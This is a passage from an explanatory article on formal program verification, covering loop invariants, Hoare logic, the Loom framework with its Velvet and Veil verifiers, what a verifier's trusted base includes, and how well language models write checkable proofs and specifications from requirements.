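# Foundational multi-modal program verifiers, and how far learned verifiers can be trusted

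## What a program verifier proves and what a learned model adds

Program verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what it should. Testing, the usual alternative, compares the program's results with the expected ones only for the inputs that somebody tried, whereas a proof covers every permitted input. A program verifier is software that takes a program and a specification, which is a formal statement of what the program must do, and accepts the program only after proving that it meets the specification.

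In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), the computer scientist Tony Hoare set out rules for proving programs correct. He expected few programmers to use them until much stronger proof techniques arrived, and for a long time he was right, because proofs took so much work. Verifying the 8,700 lines of C in seL4, the core of an operating system, had taken 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years by 2009, according to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025). Large language models can now write much of the proof, and often the program and the specification as well. Whether to trust the result depends on which of these a machine checks afterwards.

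### A loop and its proof

The course notes *Loop Invariants* use a short program that adds up the whole numbers from 0 to n − 1:

```
s := 0
i := 0
while i < n do
    s := s + i
    i := i + 1
```

For n = 4 the loop adds 0, 1, 2 and 3 and stops with s = 6. In general the answer should be n(n − 1)/2. A specification of this program has two halves. The precondition is what must hold before the program starts, here n ≥ 0. The postcondition is what must hold when it ends, here s = n(n − 1)/2. Writing the program between the two gives a Hoare triple:

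{n ≥ 0} program {s = n(n − 1)/2}

The triple means that if the precondition holds at the start, and the program finishes, then the postcondition holds at the end.

For code without loops, a verifier can work out the effect of each assignment in turn. A loop defeats this method, because the number of passes depends on n and the proof has to cover every n. The way round is a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the loop and after every pass through it. Here the invariant is

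s = i(i − 1)/2 and i ≤ n.

With n = 4, the pair (i, s) runs through (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 3) and (4, 6), and the invariant holds at all five points. That is still only a test. The proof needs three conditions, each of them for all values of the variables:

- The invariant is true at the start. With i = 0 and s = 0, the formula gives 0 = 0, and i ≤ n follows from the precondition n ≥ 0.
- Each pass preserves it. Suppose it holds and i < n, so that the loop runs again. The new sum is i(i − 1)/2 + i, which equals (i + 1)i/2, and that is the formula with i + 1 in place of i. Since i was below n, i + 1 is at most n.
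- It is sufficient at the end. When the loop stops, i < n is false. Together with i ≤ n this forces i = n, and the formula becomes s = n(n − 1)/2, the postcondition.

These are the loop's verification conditions. A verifier generates them from the program, the specification and the invariant, and they contain only arithmetic and logic. If they are all true, the triple holds for every n.

Checking the conditions is routine once somebody has the invariant. Finding the invariant is harder, and no general method can always do it. The notes include several candidates that fail. The initial facts, s = 0 and i = 0, are no longer both true after one pass, and the postcondition is true only at the end. The formula s = i(i − 1)/2 is true at the start and stays true after every pass, but it is too weak on its own. When the loop exits, the verifier can add only i ≥ n, and for n = 4 the values i = 5 and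 s = 10 satisfy both formulas but not the postcondition. Adding the clause i ≤ n rules out these values. The clause i < n would be too strong, because the last pass makes i equal to n.

The triple as it stands does not cover two things, and the first is whether the program finishes. Without the two lines inside the loop, all three conditions would still hold because the variables would never change, but the program would run forever for any n above 0. Hoare noted this gap in the rules. The guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, describes the usual fix, which is to name a quantity, such as n − i here, that shrinks with each pass and cannot fall below zero.

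The other is the difference between numbers in mathematics and numbers in a computer. *Loops and invariants*, in the documentation for the Rust verifier Verus, has a similar loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n in 32-bit arithmetic. Its precondition requires the total to stay below 2³², which limits n to at most 92,681. Without a condition like this, the proof would be about numbers that the machine cannot store.

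### Auto-active verifiers and proof assistants

Program verifiers come in two families, which differ in who does the proving. In an auto-active verifier, such as Dafny or Verus, the user writes the precondition, postcondition and invariants into the program text. The tool generates the verification conditions and passes them to an SMT solver, an automatic program such as Z3 or cvc5 that decides whether formulas over numbers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied. To check a condition, the solver negates it and searches for a counterexample, a set of values that makes the negation true. If it establishes that there are none, the condition holds. For the summation loop without the clause i ≤ n, it could return the counterexample i = 5 and s = 10 from above.

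A solver may also fail to reach an answer. Solvers cannot always decide arithmetic that multiplies one variable by another, as in i(i − 1). *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development* (Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of 14 experienced Dafny users, gives the example of a method that takes a discount off a price with one multiplication. Dafny cannot prove that the result is never negative until the programmer adds the relevant fact about products as a hint. When verification fails, according to the Dafny guide, either the code and the specification disagree or the prover was not capable enough, and it can be hard to find out which.

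In a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, the user builds a proof in steps. Many steps are commands, called tactics, that run their own searches. The result must be a complete proof in a small formal language, and a separate program, the proof kernel, checks it. The handbook *Type Checking in Lean 4* traces this design to the de Bruijn criterion, which lets readers trust a proof by relying on the kernel alone, even if the search has bugs. Lean's kernel is small enough that outsiders can write a second one and recheck the same proofs. The user often has to spell out what a solver would find unaided, but a proof assistant can handle statements that a solver cannot.

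The solver searches for an answer, and the user of an auto-active verifier has to trust both that answer and the part of the tool that generated the conditions. The kernel only checks a finished proof, which is why it can be so much smaller.

### What "foundational" and "multi-modal" mean

The part of a verifier that generates verification conditions is itself a program and can have bugs. If it left out the condition on what holds at the end of the loop, the trivial invariant 0 = 0 would pass the remaining two conditions, and the verifier would accept the summation program with any postcondition. *Foundational Multi-Modal Program Verifiers* (Gladshtein, Pîrlea and colleagues, 2026) calls a verifier foundational if it has been proved sound inside a general-purpose proof assistant with a small trusted core. The proof rules out such bugs by establishing, as a machine-checked theorem, that a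 program meets its specification whenever its verification conditions are true. Users then have to trust the proof assistant's kernel instead of the verifier. The term is unrelated to foundation models, the large trained models behind chatbots. Velvet, a verifier built inside Lean with a framework called Loom, is foundational and uses no language model. Attaching a language model to Dafny does not make it foundational.

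"Multi-modal" is the easier of the two terms to misread, because machine learning already uses it for something else. Gladshtein and colleagues mean that one tool can check the same program against the same specification in several ways: running tests, searching symbolically for bugs, proving automatically with a solver, and proving interactively. With the summation loop, a user might first run it on random values of n and compare the results with the formula, then send the three conditions to a solver, and finally prove by hand any that the solver could not settle.

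In machine learning, a multimodal model takes in several kinds of data, such as text and images. In verification, the equivalent is accepting requirements in several forms, such as prose, existing source code, tables or diagrams. "Input modality" is a clearer name for this property, which is independent of how many ways a verifier can check a program. A model could read a requirement from a diagram and pass it to a tool with only one way of checking, and Velvet is multi-modal even if its user supplies only typed text.

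### A verdict and a checked proof

We can ask a learned model whether a program meets a requirement, but the only reason to trust its verdict is the model's own reliability. We can instead ask it for a proof, or part of one, and have a fixed program check the result.

Learned models have become good at judging whether a program is correct, at least when the program is small. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six current models reviewed short Python and Java programs. When asked only for a verdict, they accepted an average of 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. Those error rates are low enough for many purposes, but a user can't tell from an average whether a particular accepted program is buggy. The rates are also hard to measure, because doing so requires knowing which programs are correct. Farrag first audited the benchmarks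 against the strongest public tests, but later counterexamples still exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit.

A model can also reach a correct verdict through a wrong argument. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) gave models a loop from a program that draws the Mandelbrot set, together with an optimized version, and asked whether the two always compute the same thing. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both correctly answered that they do, and gave plausible-sounding reasons. But Opus claimed that the variables x and y agree in the two programs whenever the outer loop begins a pass. The original program resets them at the end of one pixel and the optimized program at the start of the next, so they can differ in between. On a small run, the original has (0, 0) at that point and the optimized version has (5, 0). In the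 terms of the summation example, Opus had proposed a false invariant, which could not be detected from its verdict alone.

Wang and colleagues then had the models write their arguments in a format that software can check step by step. The false relation fails that check. Opus at first assumed the relation between the two outer loops without proving it. In the first round of refinement it derived that relation from an invariant with three cases, and in the second it completed the proof by filling in the missing loop bodies. On 200 pairs of equivalent programs, each of the five models reached the right verdict at least 66% of the time, while the share of proofs accepted without feedback ranged from 36% to 94%. Reporting the failed steps to the models raised the overall share of accepted proofs from 56.4% to 80%. The models' own checking could not replace the software check, since they accepted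 27 of 411 claims that the solver cvc5 had refuted.

A checked proposal needs no trust in the model that made it. In *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a system for C programs, the model supplies only a proposed loop invariant. An existing verifier then checks whether the proposal really is an invariant of the program, and whether the property the user cares about follows if the invariant is assumed. The system reports the property as proved only if both checks succeed. If the verifier cannot confirm the invariant, the result is inconclusive unless the property fails even under the assumption. In that case the system reports the property as false, because an assumption can only remove runs of the program, so any run that fails under it is also a run of the original program. The paper proves that every conclusive answer is right, provided the underlying verifier is sound.

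That theorem does not depend on the quality of the model, which affects only how often the system succeeds. Among nine models, the least successful produced a verified invariant for 342 of 866 programs and the most successful for 710, but properties proved with either model's help are equally certain.

### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose a model proposes s = i(i + 1)/2 for the summation loop, which is the formula for the sum of the integers from 1 to i. It is true at the start, but after one pass i is 1 and s is still 0, while the formula gives 1. The solver therefore refutes it, and the model has to try again. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the verifier of that name, describes this cycle, in which the solver checks each candidate, the verifier keeps the valid ones, and the others go back to the model for another attempt. The experiments in *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) limited the wasted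 work by allowing five proposals per program and five seconds per solver query. Kleppmann concludes more generally that a hallucinated proof does no harm, because the checker rejects it and forces the model to retry.

That conclusion holds for most, but not all, of what a model may supply. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) describes the full task, called vericoding, in which a system starts from a prose description and produces everything else. For the summation program, the system produces five artefacts.

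| Artefact | In the summation example | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | n ≥ 0 before, s = n(n − 1)/2 after | The checker may accept a proof of something nobody asked for |
| Program | The loop | No valid proof exists |
| Loop invariant | s = i(i − 1)/2 and i ≤ n | At least one verification condition fails |
| Lemma (an auxiliary fact that the proof uses) | i(i − 1) + 2i = (i + 1)i | The lemma has no valid proof |
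| Proof | The steps that establish the three conditions | The kernel rejects it |

In an auto-active verifier, the last row shrinks to a few hints, since the solver does the proving. In either family, a checker compares the program with the specification but has nothing to compare the specification with. If someone asks for "the sum of the numbers up to n", the loop from the course notes returns 6 for n = 4, and the loop in the Verus documentation returns 10. Each has a valid proof that it meets its own specification, but no checker can establish which one the person wanted. A specification can also be so weak that useless programs satisfy it. One in the Dafny guide requires an absolute value only to be non-negative, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies it. Mugnier and colleagues found that for working developers, testing and code review are among the few chances to catch such errors,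 because the verifier does not flag them.

Kleppmann expects the main difficulty to move to getting the specification right, and thinks that what gets lost when a model translates between prose and formal language is a manageable risk. It may be, but using a second model to check the translation means relying again on a learned model's judgment, with all its weaknesses. In an experiment in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a model judged specifications it had written itself. It passed 49 of the 191 that concrete test cases had shown to be wrong, about a quarter.

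The other source of false results is a faulty checker, which can accept a wrong answer even when the model hasn't misunderstood anything. Farrag found that the released code for one widely used benchmark defined its test assertions but never called them, so a program that gave wrong answers could pass. A proof kernel gets far more scrutiny than a test script, but a soundness bug, an error that lets it accept a proof of something false, would have the same effect. Gladshtein and colleagues describe such bugs in today's multi-modal verifiers as relatively rare, though they do occur.

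## Building a verifier whose own rules are proved

Loom, the Lean framework from Gladshtein and colleagues, lets developers build foundational verifiers without proving each one sound from scratch. To build a verifier for a new kind of program, a developer chooses the effects those programs may have, such as changing a variable or raising an error. Loom then derives a verification condition generator with a machine-checked soundness proof. Verifiers with such proofs already existed for C and Rust, and tools such as Ivy and K could run programs as well as prove them correct. Gladshtein and colleagues knew of no earlier tool that combined soundness proofs with the ability to run programs.

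### From a program to its verification condition

Loom's introductory example is a toy language for bank withdrawals. Its programs can change one number, the account balance, and the simplest of them withdraws a given amount:

```
balance := balance - amount
```

The postcondition is balance + amount = balanceOld, where balanceOld is the starting balance. The balance is an integer and may be negative.

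Loom represents this program as an ordinary Lean function. It takes the balance b at the start and returns a pair, made up of the program's result and the balance at the end:

withdraw(amount): b ↦ ((), b − amount)

The symbol marks an empty result, because a withdrawal returns nothing besides the new balance. Functions of this shape form a monad, which is a type of computation with two standard operations. The first, pure, turns a plain value into a computation that returns it and does nothing else. The second, bind, runs one computation and passes its result to the next, much as a semicolon does between two commands. Since the program is a Lean function, Lean can run it. For example, withdrawing 30 from a balance of 100 returns the empty result and the balance 70. The proofs are about this same function, so nobody has to trust a separate description of what the language means.

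Specifications need a language of assertions. For the bank account, an assertion is a statement that is true or false of each balance, such as b = 5 or b > 0. Loom orders assertions by implication, writing p ≤ q when p implies q, so (b = 5) ≤ (b > 0). It also requires the assertions to form a complete lattice, which means that any collection of them, even an infinite one, has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. Here, the greatest lower bound is the statement that all the assertions in the collection hold, and the least upper bound is the statement that at least one does.

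A function called μ connects programs to assertions. It takes a computation that returns an assertion and produces an assertion about the starting state. For the bank account, if running the computation from balance b returns the assertion p and ends with balance b′, then the assertion μ produces is true of b exactly when p is true of b′.

Loom uses μ to compute a weakest precondition, the weakest assertion about the start that guarantees a given postcondition at the end. It takes the program m, replaces each result r with the assertion post(r), and applies μ:

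wp(m, post) = μ(m with each result r replaced by post(r))

For the withdrawal, μ evaluates the postcondition at the final balance. So wp(withdraw(amount), post) is true of b exactly when post is true of b − amount. The Hoare triple {pre} m {post} then means pre ≤ wp(m, post), and for the withdrawal this becomes

for all amount, b and balanceOld: if b = balanceOld, then (b − amount) + amount = balanceOld.

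That is the program's verification condition. Only arithmetic is left, and for the run that starts at 100 it reduces to 70 + 30 = 100. Lean's search tactic aesop proves the general statement, and the kernel checks the proof.

### Why the derivation is sound

A developer who supplies μ must also prove that it obeys two laws:

- For a computation that only returns the assertion p, μ gives back p.
- μ is monotone. Suppose that a computation m can continue with f or with g, and that f always leads to an assertion at least as strong as g does. Then m followed by f must also lead to an assertion at least as strong as m followed by g.

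From these laws Gladshtein and colleagues prove in Lean, once for every possible μ, three properties of the weakest precondition:

- wp(pure(x), post) = post(x)
- wp(m then f, post) = wp(m, r ↦ wp(f(r), post))
- If post₁ implies post₂, then wp(m, post₁) implies wp(m, post₂).

The equation for "m then f" lets a generator work through a long program one command at a time, starting from the end. If a program withdraws 30 and then 20, post(b) becomes post(b − 20) and then post(b − 50). The implication property makes proofs reusable, since a proof that the balance ends at 5 also proves that it ends above zero.

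A developer using Loom cannot leave out one of a loop's conditions without proving that the remaining ones suffice, and no such proof exists. However, the theorem does not fix μ. Several choices can satisfy both laws for the same kind of program, and each gives "verified" a different meaning.

Weakest preconditions also suit automatic solvers better than describing each command as a relation between the states before and after it. Joining two commands described this way requires stating that some intermediate state exists. If the state itself contains relations, as it does in many models of distributed systems, SMT solvers cannot handle that statement. *Veil* (Pîrlea, Gladshtein and colleagues, 2025), which presents the Loom team's earlier verifier for such systems, avoids the problem by nesting weakest preconditions. Loom keeps this approach for every effect it supports.

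### Adding effects one at a time

Most programs combine several effects. A monad transformer adds one effect to any existing type of computation. For example, StateT adds a changeable variable, ExceptT adds errors, and NonDetT adds free choices. Gladshtein and colleagues' main theoretical contribution is the monad transformer algebra, a matching construction for proofs. For each transformer, it gives a rule for extending the assertions and μ that works whatever other effects the computation already has.

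Take a new variable with values of type σ. An assertion becomes a function that takes a value of the variable and returns an assertion of the old kind. The new μ runs the computation m from a value s, applies the assertion that m returns to the variable's final value s′, and leaves the rest to the old μ:

μ_new(m)(s) = μ_old(m(s) with each pair (p, s′) replaced by p(s′))

Gladshtein and colleagues proved in Lean that μ_new obeys the two laws whenever μ_old does, so a stack of four or five effects from Loom's library needs no new soundness proof. When a developer adds an effect, a further law lets Loom automatically work out the weakest preconditions that existing commands have in the larger stack.

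Suppose the withdrawal program raises the error "Insufficient funds" whenever an amount exceeds the balance. Loom can treat an error as a failure by giving it the assertion False. No starting state satisfies False, so the proof succeeds only if the precondition rules the error out, for example by requiring the balance to cover the withdrawals. For an effect outside the library, the developer has to prove the laws and derive the weakest preconditions of its basic commands, which Gladshtein and colleagues describe as mostly mechanical.

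### A loop that may never end

To make several withdrawals in one session, the toy language needs a loop:

```
tmp := amounts
while tmp is not empty do
    balance := balance - first element of tmp
    tmp := tmp without its first element
```

The postcondition is now balance + sum(amounts) = balanceOld, and the invariant is

balance + sum(amounts) = balanceOld + sum(tmp).

If the balance starts at 100 and the amounts are 30 and 20, both sides of the invariant equal 150 at the start, 120 after one pass and 100 at the end. At that point tmp is empty, so its sum is zero and the invariant reduces to the postcondition.

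A loop may run forever, so a function that always returns a final balance can no longer represent every program. Loom adds the output `none` for a run that never ends. μ must also assign a value to `none`, and either True or False satisfies the laws.

With True, every postcondition holds for an endless run, which gives partial correctness, the reading of Hoare triples in the summation example. False gives total correctness. No postcondition then holds for an endless run, so a proof also shows that the program ends. Such a proof needs a quantity that shrinks with each pass, here the length of tmp.

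Partial and total correctness need different loop rules, and using the partial rule for total correctness would be unsound. The partial rule checks only that each pass preserves the invariant. A loop that does nothing and never stops preserves the invariant True, so the rule accepts it. Under total correctness, the weakest precondition of that loop is False, so the rule's conclusion would be wrong. Loom therefore adds a condition to the partial rule that holds when none counts as True and fails when none counts as False. In a generator without a soundness proof, only testing or review would catch this mistake.

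Readers of a Velvet result need to know whether its author proved partial or total correctness. Velvet defaults to partial correctness, which doesn't require a program to terminate, whereas Dafny expects termination. In *Velvet*, the verifier's main paper, Gladshtein, Kurin and colleagues point out that their verified square-root program still passes without the line that advances its loop. The program then never ends, and it satisfies even the postcondition False. A single option switches Velvet to total correctness. Users can also prove partial correctness and termination separately, then combine the two proofs using a theorem in Velvet.

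### Choices by an opponent or a helper

Some programs leave a value unspecified. For example, a model of a bank session might let the customer choose any list of amounts whose sum does not exceed the balance. Each choice leads to its own assertion, and Loom can combine these assertions in two ways.

Demonic choice takes the greatest lower bound, so the postcondition must hold for every permitted list. Correctness proofs need this reading because the program has to work whatever the customer does. Angelic choice takes the least upper bound, so the postcondition only has to hold for one permitted list. This reading suits bug finding, where one bad run is enough to show a bug.

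In the bank example, suppose the program no longer limits the customer's choice. With a balance of 100, the customer can ask for 150 and trigger the error. To prove this can happen, the user selects angelic choice, tells Loom to count errors as success, and tries to prove the postcondition False. No run that ends normally satisfies False, and under total correctness no endless run does either. The proof can therefore succeed only if some choice leads to the error, which makes it a machine-checked proof that the program has a bug.

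Demonic choice has a trap of its own. If no value meets the constraint, the postcondition holds for all permitted values simply because there are none. In the Velvet paper, Gladshtein and colleagues close this gap by requiring in addition that at least one permitted value exists:

wp(pick x with p(x), post) = (for all x with p(x), post(x)) and (some x has p(x))

Lean needs a concrete value when it runs such a program, and Loom searches for one. Another theorem guarantees that a triple proved for every choice also holds when the program runs with the value Loom found.

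### Veil 2.0 and a protocol step that never ran

Gladshtein and colleagues built two verifiers with Loom. One, Veil 2.0, is for distributed protocols, in which several computers exchange messages to agree on a value or to take turns. The user describes the starting states, the actions that change the state, and a safety property that should always hold. Veil first searches runs of a few steps to check that the protocol can do something and does not break the property in those runs. A full proof needs an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every action preserves, like a loop invariant for the whole system. The benchmark suite contains 17 specifications of 15 protocols.

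The first version of Veil had demonic choice built into its interpretation of actions, and it derived its search for runs by negating that interpretation. The search was sound only for actions that never raised an error. In Veil 2.0, each action has one definition, and Loom's theorems connect the interpretation used for proof to the one used for search. Veil generates the weakest precondition once and rewrites it to obtain the other interpretations.

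The team's work on NOPaxos, a protocol that keeps copies of a log consistent across machines, shows why it is useful to check a protocol in several ways. The team adapted an existing specification from Ivy, and its invariant passed the automatic proof. A symbolic search confirmed that the protocol could add values to the log. The team then noticed in random simulations that one action never happened. The leader was supposed to take it after agreeing with the other machines to skip a lost request, but one of the action's preconditions was always false. The proof had succeeded because an action that never runs cannot break an invariant. The team corrected this action, several related ones and part of the invariant, then proved the new version safe. Symbolic search could have found the error in principle, but it was too slow in practice.

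Veil's automatic proofs are also slow. *Lessons from Building an Auto-Active Verifier in Lean* (Pîrlea, Gladshtein and colleagues, 2026) reports that Veil is more than ten times slower than Ivy. The gap narrows when solving takes up most of the running time, as in the largest case study, which takes 160 seconds in Veil and 50 in Ivy. On easy conditions, most of the extra time goes into the verified translation that supports Veil's soundness guarantee.

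### Velvet and the limits of its automation

Velvet, the other verifier built with Loom, handles Dafny-style programs with loops, arrays and changeable variables. Its first ten case studies include insertion sort, searches for square and cube roots, and calculations with sparse matrices, whose entries are mostly zero. To verify the product of a sparse matrix and a sparse vector, Gladshtein and colleagues split the proof into two layers. An SMT solver proved automatically that the program with its loops returns the same result as a simple recursive function. The team then proved interactively, in 300 to 400 lines, that the recursive function computes the sum in the specification.

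When automation fails, Velvet displays the unproved condition together with the facts available for proving it, and sometimes the remaining step is small. *Velvet*, an earlier workshop paper by Gladshtein, Pîrlea and colleagues with the same short title, describes a cube-root program for which the solver cvc5 left one condition unproved. The condition was identical to one of the listed facts, and a one-word Lean command finished the proof. A Dafny user in the same position would have to guess which extra assertion might help the solver.

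A test for numbers that are not prime leaves a condition with more mathematics in it. Feng and colleagues, whose LeetProof system uses a language model to write Velvet programs, give it as their introductory example. The method returns true at once if n is 0 or 1. Otherwise it looks for divisors up to the square root of n and returns the final value of found:

```
i := 2
found := false
while i * i ≤ n do
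    if i divides n then found := true
    i := i + 1
```

The specification defines a prime as a number greater than 1 with exactly two divisors, and the result must be true exactly when n is not prime. Counting all the divisors would be slow for a large n, but a specification does not have to be fast. One invariant is that found is false exactly when no number from 2 to i − 1 divides n. The other is that i ≥ 2 and (i − 1)² ≤ n.

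Velvet generates 15 verification conditions for this method, and its automation proves 14 of them. The remaining one concerns the divisors that the loop never tries. For n = 13, the loop tries 2 and 3 and stops at i = 4, because 16 is greater than 13. At that point the invariant establishes only that neither 2 nor 3 divides 13, but the postcondition also covers the numbers from 4 to 12. The missing step is that if n has a divisor d above its square root and below n, then n/d is also a divisor, and it lies between 1 and the square root. A number greater than 1 with no divisor from 2 up to its square root is therefore prime.

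A user can prove this by hand in Lean or give it to an AI prover. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already contains the fact, and the manual proof takes nine lines in the main Velvet paper's version of the program. The same proof would be difficult in Dafny because it involves a lot of integer multiplication and division, which SMT solvers handle badly.

Gladshtein and colleagues compared Velvet with Dafny on 27 programs with loops from VERINA, a benchmark of programming tasks with specifications in Lean. Velvet proved 21 automatically. The other six needed manual proofs in both tools, and Velvet's were on average 4.9 times shorter, largely because Lean's libraries already had many of the necessary lemmas. Velvet took 3.67 times as long as Dafny on average, but it finished all but two programs in under three seconds. The team picked the programs by hand and supplied the invariants, so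 the 21 out of 27 result measures how well Velvet proves verification conditions and does not predict success on programs whose invariants nobody has found.

Velvet also covers fewer kinds of program than Dafny. It does not support mutable objects shared by several parts of a program, which rules out structures such as most doubly linked lists. Pîrlea and colleagues leave open how well the approach would work for languages whose memory behaves very differently from Lean's.

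### Whether a solver's answer becomes a proof

Loom's theorem shows that a program is correct if its verification conditions are true, but those conditions still have to be proved. A Lean tactic such as aesop or grind can build a proof, which Lean's kernel checks. An SMT solver outside Lean instead reports that the negated condition has no solution. Lean can accept this result as an axiom, or another tool can try to reconstruct it as a Lean proof.

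According to the main paper, Velvet currently trusts solver results, but users could rebuild the proofs with a library called lean-smt. Pîrlea and colleagues mention in a footnote that the first version of Veil also left proof rebuilding off by default. Their later paper on the lessons of building Veil describes a setting that turns it on and makes proofs three to five times slower. The same paper lists Veil's frontend, the Lean compiler and the Lean kernel as the only parts that users have to trust, which is accurate only if the setting is on or no condition needs the solver.

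The developers' public answers were less clear. When they announced Loom in October 2025, a user asked whether it compiled solver proofs into Lean or trusted them without checking. Tan (2025), in *Loom discussion*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, replied that lean-auto, the library that sends Lean statements to solvers, has a setting that rebuilds the proof if the solver supports this. Vladimir Gladshtein added that Velvet used both lean-auto and lean-smt, and that lean-smt reduces the trusted base to the kernel. Neither said what happens by default, and *crush* (He, Zhang and Gupta, 2026) lists lean-auto's solver interface as unable to rebuild proofs. The later Velvet paper is a better guide to what users get.

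Velvet trusts its solver, so the more conditions reach the solver, the more the results depend on it. Velvet now tries grind first and can send whatever remains to a solver. In the comparison with Dafny, grind and the manual proofs were enough for 26 of the 27 programs, so the kernel had checked the proofs for those 26. Only a primality test needed cvc5, because its conditions multiply variables.

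He and colleagues measured what rebuilding costs. Their tool, crush, can either trust the solver or rebuild its proofs, and they tried it on 754 verification conditions. It proved 709 of them with the solver trusted and 693 when every proof had to pass the kernel, so trust gained only 16 conditions. Of the 754 conditions, 504 came from Velvet programs, and on these the available tools differed widely:

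| Tool | How it justifies a result | Velvet conditions proved, out of 504 |
|---|---|---|
| lean-auto | Trusts the solver | 415 |
| lean-smt | Rebuilds the solver's proof for the kernel | 302 |
| grind | Builds a proof without an outside solver | 444 |
| crush, with rebuilding on | Rebuilds the proof for the kernel | 472 |

Replacing lean-auto with lean-smt, as the Velvet paper suggests, would have lost more than a quarter of the proofs. But grind alone proved more conditions than lean-auto, with every proof checked. Rebuilding takes time, and on the 402 Velvet conditions that both crush and lean-auto proved, crush averaged 0.60 seconds with rebuilding on, compared with 0.37 seconds for lean-auto.

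Rebuilding is difficult partly because solvers often cannot produce a proof in a usable format. For 431 of 503 conditions that it had settled, cvc5 failed to write out a proof in the format that crush reads, partly because its proof writer does not cover arrays. In such cases crush takes the solver's list of the facts that led to the contradiction, and Lean tactics search for a new proof from those facts. Only 16 of the 503 conditions ended up without a checked proof.

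A user who trusts the solver's verdict also trusts the translation of the condition into the solver's language. Users of crush can add their own translation rules, and the tool does not check that these preserve the condition's meaning. A wrong rule could turn a false condition into one the solver accepts. Rebuilding the proof guards against this because the kernel checks it against the original Lean statement.

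### The trusted base next to Dafny's and Verus's

Besides the condition generator and the SMT solver, users of an auto-active verifier such as Dafny must trust at least the formal account of the language, as Pîrlea and colleagues point out. Verus has the same structure. In Velvet and Veil, the answer depends on the configuration:

| Part | Dafny and Verus | Velvet or Veil, solver trusted | Velvet or Veil, all proofs checked by the kernel |
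|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| Meaning of the language | Trusted | Given by Lean, since programs are Lean functions | Given by Lean |
| Translation from what the user types | Trusted | Trusted, unless the user reads the resulting Lean code | Trusted, unless the user reads the resulting Lean code |
| Condition generator | Trusted | Proved sound in Lean | Proved sound in Lean |
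| SMT solver and translation to it | Trusted | Trusted for the conditions that reach it | Not trusted |
| Lean kernel | Not used | Trusted | Trusted |

Other verifiers fall in between. F\*, a language that also combines a solver with interactive proof, lets developers prove their own generators correct, but its built-in generator is a trusted part of the compiler. Why3 can send conditions to solvers or proof assistants. Researchers have formalized its logic in Rocq, but not yet its programming language or generator.

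Gladshtein and colleagues define "foundational" in terms of the verifier's own rules, so the word applies to Velvet whether or not the solver is trusted. But if the solver is trusted, one wrong result from cvc5 is enough to certify an incorrect program, and the proof about the generator doesn't prevent this. A claim that a program was verified in Velvet should therefore state whether the proof covers termination and whether any condition depends on trusting a solver.

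## Writing a formal specification from prose, code and diagrams

Users of Dafny, Verus and Velvet all have to trust the specification, even if a kernel checks every proof. When a model writes the specification, its quality depends heavily on the model's input, and each kind of input can introduce a different kind of error.

| Input | What it gives the model | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prose requirement | What the program is meant to do | The wording is ambiguous, or leads to definitions that a solver cannot handle |
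| Source code | Variable names, array lengths, loops and formulas | The specification copies the program's bugs |
| Tables and formulas | Exact widths, default values and equations | One misread entry becomes a wrong requirement |
| Timing diagram | The order and delay of signal changes | The model takes a detail of one drawn example for a general rule |
| Circuit diagram | The parts and their connections | The model ignores the picture and guesses from the labels |

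### Requirements and code

Many tools that generate specifications start from the code and assume it is correct. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* They took 500 programming-contest problems and 1,403 short human-written C solutions, 500 correct and 903 wrong. Three models wrote specifications in ACSL, a specification language for C. The verifier Frama-C then generated the verification conditions and sent them to two SMT solvers. A program counted as verified only if the solvers proved every condition within 30 seconds.

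For the 500 correct programs, the models received either the code alone, the requirement and the code, or the requirement and only the function's signature, which gives the names and types of its inputs and result. The table shows how many programs Frama-C verified.

| Input | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro | GPT-5.5 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 14.8% | 16.8% | 36.6% | 22.73% |
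| Requirement and code | 14.6% | 15.6% | 25.2% | 18.47% |
| Requirement and signature | 8.2% | 9.2% | 10.4% | 9.27% |

The signature was not enough because a proof about a loop needs an invariant, and the models had to write one without the loop's code. With this input, Frama-C verified 5 of 663 attempts on programs with simple loops and none on programs with nested loops. When the models were given only the code, the verification rate still fell from about 61% for programs without loops to 17.65% for simple loops and 5.23% for nested ones.

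Adding the requirement to the code lowered the rate, which is more surprising. One contest problem shows how this can happen. The task is to count the square cells in a rhombus of order n. The rhombus of order 1 is a single cell, and each further order adds all the cells that share a side with the previous shape, so the first three answers are 1, 5 and 13. The program correctly returns 2n(n − 1) + 1.

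From the code alone, GPT-5.5 wrote the postcondition result = 2n(n − 1) + 1. Frama-C proved it immediately, since that is the expression the program returns. With the requirement as well, GPT-5.5 followed its wording and defined the count step by step:

rc(1) = 1, and rc(n) = rc(n − 1) + 4(n − 1) for n ≥ 2

The postcondition was then result = rc(n). Verification failed because proving this requires induction on n, which Frama-C and its solvers do not do without help.

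The specification that failed is more useful because a reader can compare it with the problem, while the one that passed only repeats the program. If the program had returned 2n(n − 1) by mistake, a specification copied from it would have passed just as easily. The higher rate for code alone shows that such specifications are easier to prove, not that they are better. In a multi-modal verifier such as Velvet, a user could have kept the better specification and done the induction by hand. The main step is the identity 2(n − 1)(n − 2) + 1 + 4(n − 1) = 2n(n − 1) + 1.

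### When the program is wrong

Wang and colleagues then gave the models the requirement with each of the 903 wrong programs, without mentioning that the code was wrong. A faithful specification should make verification fail. If the program passes, the specification is either too weak to exclude the bug or describes the bug as required behavior.

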